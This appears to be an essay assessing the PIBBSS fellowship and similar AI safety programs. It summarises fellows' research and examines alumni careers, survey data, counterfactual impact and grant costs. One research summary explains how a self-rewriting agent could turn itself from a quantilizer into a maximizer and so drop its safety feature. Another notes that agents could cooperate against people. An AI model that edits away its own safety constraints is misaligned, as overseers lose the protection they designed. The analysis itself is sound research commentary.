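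Weil clearly took part in the Rhode Island debate, but the other two proposals don't mention him, and legislators had their own reasons to act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* links a federal product liability bill to the suicides of teenagers who had talked to chatbots. The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes an October 2026 bill based on a model bill from privacy and consumer groups.

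Strict liability is therefore the part of Weil's work that has got furthest, and it is an established doctrine that others were also applying to AI. His most original idea, damages for near misses, isn't in any of these bills. He has not given it up, as a notice from Harvard College (2026) lists it among the topics of a talk he was due to give there in February.

### Generosity among language models

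Aron Vallinder's 2024 project studied whether AI agents would develop indirect reciprocity, a habit that helps human societies work, in which people help strangers because a good reputation will bring help from others. Vallinder was an independent researcher, and his mentor, Edward Hughes, worked at Google DeepMind. In *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Vallinder says the project draws on the theory that culture evolves under the same three conditions as species do, but that people can pick up habits from anyone, not only their parents, and can change them deliberately.

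Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested cooperation in a game played by 12 copies of one model. Each agent writes its own strategy and starts with 10 units of a resource. In each round the agents form pairs, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, which receives twice that amount. Givers and receivers swap roles each round, and no two agents meet twice, so they can't repay gifts directly. The giver can see how the receiver has behaved recently.

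After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join the next game. The cycle repeats for ten generations. The researchers compare it to how companies and users replace AI systems that perform poorly.

A standard result says when it pays to help only people with a good reputation:

q × b > c

Gifts in this game are worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver, so cooperation can last only if the chance that the giver knows the receiver's reputation is above one half. The agents always saw some of the receiver's record, which made cooperation fairly easy to sustain.

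Agents who give to everyone do just as well as agents who refuse to help the selfish, so the unconditional givers can gradually replace the refusers, and selfish agents can then return. Stable cooperation requires a norm that lets agents refuse to help a selfish agent without damaging their own reputation.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents finished with the most resources, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude's strategies became more elaborate over the generations, with more ways to punish selfish agents, and some also depended on how the receiver's earlier partners had treated others. GPT-4o's strategies became more suspicious and cautious. When the researchers let agents pay to reduce another agent's resources, Claude's societies became richer still, but the other two did not. Results also varied between runs of the same model, apparently depending on the agents' initial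 strategies.

According to the podcast's host, Claude's agents reached 3,000 to 5,000 units, Gemini's a few hundred, and GPT-4o's hardly more than they started with. The host puts the maximum at 32,000. These gaps look enormous, but gifts in this game compound like interest. If every agent always gave away the same share of what it had, the averages after 12 rounds would be:

| Share given each time | Average final resources per agent |
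|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Real agents don't give a fixed share, but if they did, Claude's agents could finish about ten times richer than Gemini's by giving roughly three-quarters of their resources each time while Gemini's gave half. That is a clear difference in behavior, though much smaller than you would guess from the scores.

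It is less certain that evolution caused the increase in cooperation. Selfish agents do well in any group that fails to punish them, so keeping the richest half could just as easily have made the population less generous. Claude may instead write a more generous strategy whenever it reads several others. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that Vallinder and Hughes recognized this possibility and couldn't rule it out. Its own experiment includes a comparison group without selection, but its agents don't know the rules of their market, so it can't show whether selection caused the increase in the donor game.

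*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticizes the project for giving agents reliable records from a central source and for using a game of limited length. Agents that know which round is last gain nothing by giving in it, so they have less reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the start. Vallinder and Hughes partly avoided this by not telling the agents how many rounds there would be. The criticism about records is harder to answer, because AI agents that meet on the internet may know very little about one another. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* replaces the central records with gossip.

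Nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment with current models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tests four newer models, but it uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players meet many times and can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. The study it extends found that both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tended to cooperate in that game. GPT-4o may therefore cooperate when a partner can retaliate but not when only its reputation is at stake. This makes The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's Claude AI cooperates better than OpenAI and Google models, study finds*, too broad.

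Even so, this is one of PIBBSS's better examples of using ideas from the social sciences. The theory of reputation gave the researchers a game with a known structure, and they published their code. The podcast's host thought that economists and social scientists could now do such work with very little technical skill. Vallinder and Hughes point out that cooperation among AI agents is not always good, since agents could cooperate against people.

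### Learning a community's rules

On the podcast, Hughes defended small laboratory games by citing the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied a Swiss mountain village where, under a rule from 1517, no citizen could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. Villagers managed the land well without a distant government policing them. Ostrom could not go back and change the rule to see what would happen, so she recreated the problem with volunteers in a laboratory.

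In 2023, Ninell Oldenburg studied how an AI agent that joins a community could learn its rules. According to Nora and Dusan, she built a simulated community in which new agents assume that everyone follows some shared set of rules. They learn what those rules are by watching existing members obey and break them. The simulation included rules about property and payment for work that benefits the group.

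For example, suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rule forbids picking a neighbor's apples. If the rule exists, 95 percent of people walk past the tree. If it doesn't, 60 percent still do, because they are not hungry. After three people walk past, the newcomer should raise the probability of the rule to about 80 percent. If a fourth person then takes an apple, the probability falls to about 33 percent. One violation outweighs three cases of obedience here because people often walk past the tree even when there is no rule.

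If the neighbors then fined the apple thief, the newcomer would conclude something different, since a fine makes little sense without a rule. An agent that only copied the most common behavior would miss this. The approach is attractive for alignment because people could give an AI system a way to learn local rules instead of writing them all down in advance.

Oldenburg also tested whether a group of such agents would settle on stable common rules even if they started with different beliefs. Her assumption that every agent believes shared rules exist makes this more likely. If a few agents avoid the apple tree by chance, the others can conclude that picking apples is forbidden, and their obedience then persuades the next newcomer. Agents could keep a pointless or harmful rule alive in the same way, so a system that learns a community's rules still needs some way to judge them.

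### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Cecilia Wood's project on agents that can alter their own utility functions also began with a standard tool of economics, expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility, with a fixed utility function. Wood found that a broader theory is needed to describe an agent that can change that function or its way of making decisions, because the function is then one of the things the agent can choose.

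She applied this to a safety proposal called a quantilizer, which picks at random from a set of good actions instead of always taking the best one. This is meant to avoid the strange and extreme actions that may score highest. Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions, worth 1 to 100 points, and picks at random from the top ten. It earns 95.5 points on average, whereas an agent that always takes the best action earns 100. If the first agent can rewrite itself and compares only those averages, it will turn itself into the second, and the safety feature will disappear. The feature might survive if the agent also picked at random among its good options for rewriting itself.

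Economists study a human version of this problem, called dynamic inconsistency. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days would rather take the $100 immediately than wait another day for the $110. That person might pay today to prevent the later change of mind, and an AI system with the same preferences would have a reason to rewrite itself to prevent it.

One mentor in the 2023 survey said a fellow had taught them the theorem that a weak form of "reflective stability" is equivalent to dynamic consistency. Roughly, an agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to change how it makes decisions. The comment is anonymous, but the theorem fits Wood's project best. If the theorem is hers, she connected a question alignment researchers ask about future machines to one economists have studied for decades.

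Martín Soto's updateless agents keep to a plan even after learning something that makes it unattractive. In a common example, a very accurate predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to an agent that would have handed over the $100 after tails. An agent that has just seen tails gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

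The logical version replaces the coin with a fact such as whether the millionth digit of pi is even. The agent could calculate the digit, so it has to decide how much mathematics to ignore when it chooses its policy. It will refuse to pay if it ignores too little, but ignoring too much may commit it to a plan that a little arithmetic would have ruled out.

Soto found an algorithm that has many of the properties he wanted but lacks some important ones. He also worked out which properties are mathematically impossible to combine, which can save other researchers from searching for a perfect solution that doesn't exist. But according to Nora and Dusan, the desired properties were only loosely defined at the start, so someone who defined them differently might reach another conclusion.

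### Language models as a subject for philosophers

Some PIBBSS fellows worked on how to study a machine's mind, or on whether it has one. Eleni Angelou began in 2023 with experiments on how easily prompts could steer language models, which led to a paper comparing two ways of studying the models. One resembles behavioral psychology and uses only inputs and outputs, while the other resembles neuroscience and examines the model's internal workings. The choice matters in practice because a model that behaves well in every test may still have learned something that would make it behave badly elsewhere.

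In 2024 Euan McLean worked on how to look for conscious experience in language models. He proposed experiments on metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own mental states, and distinguished direct from indirect forms. When a model's output expresses uncertainty about an answer, the model may be detecting something about its own internal state, or it may be recognizing a kind of question that most people find hard. One possible test is to show the question and answer to a second model. If the second model can judge the first one's uncertainty equally well, the first probably has no special access to its own state.

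McLean's mentor thought the work contained valuable new ideas. PIBBSS also reports that McLean considerably changed his views on computational functionalism, the theory that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Metacognition is easier to test than consciousness, but a system may have one without the other. For example, a thermostat with a fault detector monitors its own state, but few people think it has experiences.

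Erin Cooper's 2023 project was about what separates honest communication by an AI system from deception and manipulation, and what would justify a user in trusting such a system. Hers is the only project that year marked as having no written work. Her questions have become more practical since then, as more people take advice from chatbots.

The 2024 list has no such label. The entry for Shaun Raviv, the journalist in that cohort, describes no research result. Baram Sosis's entry links only to a recorded talk. He tried several ways to measure what language models believe as they reason step by step, and attempted to apply models of bounded rationality, which describe how people decide with limited time and information. A project with only a talk listed may still have led to a paper. Vallinder's entry also links only to a talk, but he and Hughes released their paper in December 2024 and later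 published a version through AAMAS, a conference on AI agents (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025).

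## Where alumni went and how much the fellowship caused

By mid-2026 the PIBBSS Fellowship had more than 73 alumni. According to PIBBSS, they now work in universities, government and AI safety labs, or do research independently. About 23 of them came after the first three cohorts, enough for one more cohort, so the total probably includes everyone who had finished the fellowship by then. Because the list of destinations includes universities, it would cover a neuroscientist who went straight back to her old laboratory.

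PIBBSS names some of its alumni's employers, including Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, Harvard and Google, but doesn't give the number of alumni at each, and there seems to be no public breakdown elsewhere. The closest is six endorsements on PrincInt's home page, which give each person's position.

| Alum | Earlier field | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Kirchner | Neuroscience | Researcher at Anthropic |
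| Daniel Herrmann | Philosophy | Assistant professor of philosophy, University of North Carolina |
| Gabriel Weil | Law | Assistant professor of law, Touro; part of the Institute for Law & AI |
| Agustín Martinez Suñé | Computer science | Postdoc at Oxford |
| Eleni Angelou | Philosophy of science | Fellow at GovAI |
| Joel Christoph | Economics | Doctoral researcher and founder of 10Billion.org |

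Of the six, only Kirchner works at an AI company, and two are professors in the disciplines they came from. Organizations choose their endorsements, so we can't infer from these six what share of the 73 took either path.

### What the PIBBSS organizers judged

The organizers were impressed by the research progress of 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows in 2022, and believed that 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk. They also thought that the work or careers of 12 fellows would have been significantly different without the fellowship. According to PIBBSS, some fellows had changed research direction or career, some had taken jobs, and some were helping to build the field, but it doesn't say how many were in each group.

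The organizers chose the number 12 mainly because many fellows had known little or nothing about AI risk before the fellowship. This is good evidence of the fellowship's effect that summer, since a biologist who has barely heard of alignment in May is unlikely to be working on it by herself in August. It is weaker evidence of the effect in later years, because ChatGPT appeared less than three months after the fellowship ended and drew many scientists to AI who had never done a fellowship. Some of the 12 might have moved into AI then anyway.

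Before that summer, the organizers had worried that people from such varied fields would be less likely to stay with alignment. They saw no sign of this afterwards but thought it was too early to tell. A year later, Nora and Dusan were pleasantly surprised by how many fellows remained committed, and believed that the program had caused more moves into AI risk research than in 2022. They again did not count these fellows, but their examples in the PIBBSS review include some who taught university courses on AI safety, joined the Astra fellowship, or went to work at the safety organizations Apart and Transformative Futures Institute.

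The 2024 review from PIBBSS describes Clarke's move from biomedical research as having high counterfactual value and makes a similar claim about Liokumovich. The organizers knew both of them well, which helps a lot in judging what they would have done without the fellowship, but the organizers also needed to raise money for the next cohort.

The mentors' survey answers were mostly favorable, but they are less useful here because a mentor can be very pleased with a physicist's summer work even if the physicist then returns to physics for good. In 2022, between 57 and 86 percent of mentors thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, a range that allows for the four who did not reply. In 2024, most of those who answered found mentoring for PIBBSS more useful than their typical work.

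### The MATS figures

MATS currently reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. It also counts more than 215 research publications over four years, with more than 17,000 citations. That is about 79 citations per publication, though a few well-known papers can raise the average a great deal.

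In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from late 2021 to summer 2023, and 72 people replied, a response rate of 46 percent. Of those who replied, 49 percent were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently.

At that response rate, there were about 157 alumni, so about 85 did not answer. Roughly 56 respondents were doing alignment work, but the share among all alumni depends on how many of those who did not answer were too.

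| Share of the 85 doing alignment work | Share of all 157 |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 39%, half the rate among respondents | 57% |
| 78%, the same rate as respondents | 78% |
| All | 90% |

Neither extreme is plausible, but the true figure is more likely to be below 78 percent than above it, because people who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. An unsigned overview of MATS data makes the same point about a later alumni survey and recommends treating that survey's results as an upper bound.

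The 78 percent also includes people in quite different situations. An independent researcher may have a large grant or be living on savings between job applications, and one respondent wrote that short-term grants had become too stressful. If we count only the 49 percent with jobs or internships, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 22 to 76 percent.

When MATS published the survey, it was also using public information to find out where every alumnus worked, and it promised to share the results. The 75 percent may come from that effort. If it did, and if the same rate and definition applied to the 157 early alumni, about 62 of the 85 who did not answer would have been in the field. That is close to the respondents' rate, so nonresponse bias would have been small. But "transparency and security" may cover jobs that the 2024 survey would have left out.

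Some jobs are hard to classify under any definition. MATS first reported that five alumni were working on AI capabilities, then corrected this to three, only one of whom had replied in time to be in the statistics. Two described their work as pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment, and the third said they worked with safety-related startups. People who think Anthropic makes AI development safer might count all three as successes, while people who think it speeds up a dangerous race might count only the third.

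Results also look less impressive soon after a program ends. MATS reviewed its spring 2024 extension within five months and found 61 percent of fellows working full-time on AI safety, but 6 percent at technical safety organizations. A third were independent researchers, 22 percent were pursuing a doctorate, and 17 percent had not found a job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow doing so. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 18 people, in which case one person's new job would change a figure by more than five points.

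An unsigned 2025 analysis of a larger MATS survey, with 123 replies, is little help on employment because its figures are inconsistent. In the table, at least 83 percent of respondents from every cohort are at AI safety organizations, and at least half of every cohort are also at frontier labs. In the summary, the share at safety organizations is 50 to 80 percent or more. The figures on what alumni valued are more believable. Thirty-two credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Scientists from other fields may need the connections and reference most, since people who hire for alignment work don't know their existing referees.

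### A count from LinkedIn

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is a rare attempt to count alumni across programs. Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs, including 218 from MATS and 31 from PIBBSS. Clay estimated that about 80 percent were still working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. About 30 people, or 4.5 percent, were at frontier labs but not on safety teams.

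Clay calls the 80 percent figure directional. He produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and judged by eye whether each job belonged to the field. Several readers were surprised that the figure was so high. The sample also leaves out anyone who doesn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who went back to ecology has less reason to list a summer spent on AI. The 31 PIBBSS fellows in the sample are well under half of those who have completed the program.

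The data on repeat fellowships are more reliable, because a profile either lists a second fellowship or doesn't. Of the 647 people, 139 had done at least one other fellowship. Among the 31 from PIBBSS, three did another fellowship afterwards and five had done one before, so PIBBSS was not the way into the field for about one in six of them. When someone does two fellowships, both programs can count that person as a success, so adding their totals would overstate how many researchers they produced.

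These figures all group people from other sciences with programmers, and no published figure shows whether biologists, for example, stay in alignment as often as software engineers. In the 2024 MATS survey, 20 percent of respondents had a doctorate as their highest degree, but the published results do not give the subject. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis, sorts applicants by level of education but not by subject. Clay lists academic background among the questions his data could answer but has not answered it. He also gives no separate employment rate for PIBBSS, whose fellows nearly all come from other fields.

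### Alumni who went back to their own field

One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was a postdoc working on other topics who still thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Both had gone back to a university, but the doctoral student could count as doing alignment research, while the postdoc presumably would not.

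This cutoff is reasonable for MATS, which exists to supply AI safety with researchers, but it fits PIBBSS less well. Herrmann credits his 2022 fellowship with showing him how to connect academic philosophy and AI safety, which he does as a philosophy professor. Weil kept his law school post while he worked on liability for AI. If the aim is to bring knowledge from one field into another, a law professor who stays and teaches future judges may do more than one who leaves to join a safety organization.

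PIBBSS has used both standards. In its Manifund request for money for its affiliates, it cited alumni who had founded organizations, such as Simplex, or taken safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. In its annual reviews, it also credits connections between fields. One 2022 fellow organized a workshop on AI risk at an artificial life conference, and three were writing an introduction to the subject for physicists and biologists. Liokumovich might supervise doctoral students in AI safety at Toronto, and Martinez Suñé began setting up a scholarship program for Argentina.

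Counting academia as a destination groups alumni who teach a course on AI safety with those who have dropped the subject. PIBBSS could separate them by asking, for example, whether each alumnus has published, taught or supervised anything related to AI safety in the past year. With 73 alumni, one person could check most of the answers in a week or two.

### What would have happened anyway

Even a complete and accurate list of jobs would not show what the fellowships caused. Suppose 75 of 100 former fellows work in the field. The program added 15 researchers if 60 of them would have entered it anyway, but 55 if only 20 would have.

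MATS fellows may well have entered the field without the program. MATS accepts about one applicant in 20 and prefers people with relevant experience, so someone who can get in, and is willing to give up three months for it, probably has other ways to enter the field. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done that winter otherwise, 24 percent said alignment research by themselves and 13 percent said alignment research with a mentor. The rest might still have entered the field a year later.

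Scientists from other fields are probably less likely to enter AI safety without help, which is the best argument that PIBBSS has a larger effect per fellow than MATS. Weil, for instance, had not seen a role for himself in the field before his fellowship. But such fellows may also be less likely to stay in the field afterward. A program could therefore have a smaller share of alumni in AI safety than MATS and still have a larger effect.

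The 2024 survey also covered what difference alumni thought MATS had made. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research during or since the program, most commonly as a LessWrong post. Seventy-eight percent said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS doesn't separate the two answers, so the 78 percent may include people who saw only a small chance that they wouldn't have published otherwise. Ten percent thought MATS had brought the publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. Only 8 percent thought it had made the work much better.

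Some claims are much larger. One person credited MATS with the existence of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. Others were unsure whether the effect had been good. One would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was less than 70 percent confident that the change was an improvement. Another left feeling out of place among AI safety researchers and lost interest in the field for a while.

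*C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis by MATS, lists publications by cohort, which allows a comparison between fellows who got more of the program and fellows who got less. Among people whose last cohort was 6.0, the summer 2024 program, 26 of 42 had published something, compared with 31 of 33 for cohort 6.1, apparently the extension of that program. But MATS had chosen the second group to continue, and they had more time to write with support, so we would expect them to publish at a higher rate even if the extension had taught them nothing.

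### Comparing people near the cutoff

A better method is to compare the later careers of applicants who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly missed. The two groups should be about equally able and interested, so a large difference would probably come from the program.

MATS had a cutoff of this kind in summer 2026, when roughly the 600 highest-scoring applicants went on to the final stage, but it was too low for this comparison. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had passed the Empirical track's cutoff in the normal way. If almost nobody just above the cutoff gets a place, comparing applicants on either side of it can't show the effect of getting one.

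A comparison at the end of the selection process is more promising. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. Researchers could compare the people who barely received an offer with those who stayed on the list, ideally within the same stream, so that both had impressed the same mentor. The two groups would not be identical, since mentors ranked the people they liked best first. But MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants as largely guesswork, at least when based on the application.

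One cohort would not be enough. Suppose MATS followed 63 people it admitted and 63 it did not, and three years later 80 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second were working in AI safety. The 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so it could just about be due to chance. Three cohorts would reduce the margin to about 9 points.

Some rejected applicants also reapply or join other programs. In summer 2026, 569 of about 2,200 applicants had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, and others will have gone to PIBBSS, ERA or another program. The comparison would therefore measure the advantage of getting into MATS this time over applicants' next best option. A funder deciding whether to expand MATS wants to know that, but it would be little help in predicting what would happen if all the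 fellowships closed.

PIBBSS has no published score, so it would need another way to measure its effect. It could fill half of its 20 places in the usual way and draw the other ten by lot from 20 finalists whom mentors would be equally happy to supervise. After five cohorts, the lottery would have admitted 50 people and turned down 50. If 60 percent of those admitted worked on AI safety and 40 percent of the others did, the difference would be 20 points with a margin of error of about 19, only just enough to rule out chance. Five years is a long time to wait, and some mentors would hate the lottery. Tracking rejected finalists without a lottery would be easier but less convincing, and PIBBSS could start with the people it has already interviewed.

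No program appears to have published a comparison of this kind. MATS came closest when its analysts studied applicants who had reached the final stage by unusual routes. Mentors ranked five of the 14 applicants whom MATS had advanced for their coding test results alone, and none of the 14 lowest-scoring regular applicants. This helps MATS choose better, but the analysts followed these applicants only until the mentors made their decisions. Clay has asked for collaborators to work on counterfactual effects, and several people who run fellowships have told him that they badly want the answer.

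Even a good study of this kind would measure the effect only on people who barely got in, whereas PIBBSS expects much of its value to come from a few exceptional cases. If a fellowship's best result is an organization like Simplex, the organization's founders were probably never close to being rejected, so the study would miss the effect on them.

### What funders paid and what it bought

Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* records three grants totaling $1,686,290 for a summer research fellowship for academics. They were awarded in April 2025 on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder. The earlier grants were much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)*, which reproduces the funder's description, lists a $239,000 grant from March 2023. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* lists $305,000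 from January 2022 for the first fellowship but doesn't name the funder.

| Grant | Amount | Fellows that year | Amount per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | $305,000 | 20 | $15,250 |
| March 2023 | $239,000 | 18 | $13,300 |
| April 2025 | $1,686,290 | About 23 | $73,000 |

The last column does not show the cost of a fellow, because PIBBSS has usually had several funders at once. In 2024 they included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports fellows at both PIBBSS and MATS, but there seem to be no public figures for how much it pays each program. The 2025 grants may also cover more than one summer. At PIBBSS's estimate of $30,000 for each additional fellow, those grants would pay for 56 people, nearly three cohorts, although the estimate probably leaves out most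 staff costs.

For comparison, Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — 2025 Summer Fellowship* records $350,000 for up to 15 fellows, or at least $23,000 each. MATS is probably more expensive, since the stipend alone is $19,200. Some of that money may not affect who joins, since 30 percent of alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. But the survey could not reach people who stayed away because the stipend was too low, and a postdoc with children is more likely to be one of them than a recent graduate.

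To get from the cost of a place to the cost of a researcher, a funder needs to know how many fellows would have entered the field anyway:

cost per additional researcher = cost per fellow ÷ (share in the field with the program − share without it)

Suppose a place costs $30,000 and 80 percent of fellows end up in AI safety, roughly Clay's estimate for all nine programs.

| Share who would have entered anyway | Cost per additional researcher |
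|---|---|
| 20% | $50,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 |
| 70% | $300,000 |

Nobody has measured the values in the first column, so the true cost could be inside or outside this range. The formula also treats every researcher as equally valuable and ignores timing. If a fellow would have entered the field a year later anyway, the program added only one year of her work. The formula also leaves out the time mentors could have spent on their own research and whatever the fellow would have contributed to cancer biology or climate law.

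A deeper difficulty, according to Kidd, is that most of the benefit of AI safety work is supposed to come from lowering the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, and nobody can directly observe that change in risk in the near term. He warns that the measures people use instead may be highly misleading. He would still like someone to evaluate AI safety programs the way GiveWell evaluates charities, and would fund the work himself if he did not help run one of the programs being evaluated.
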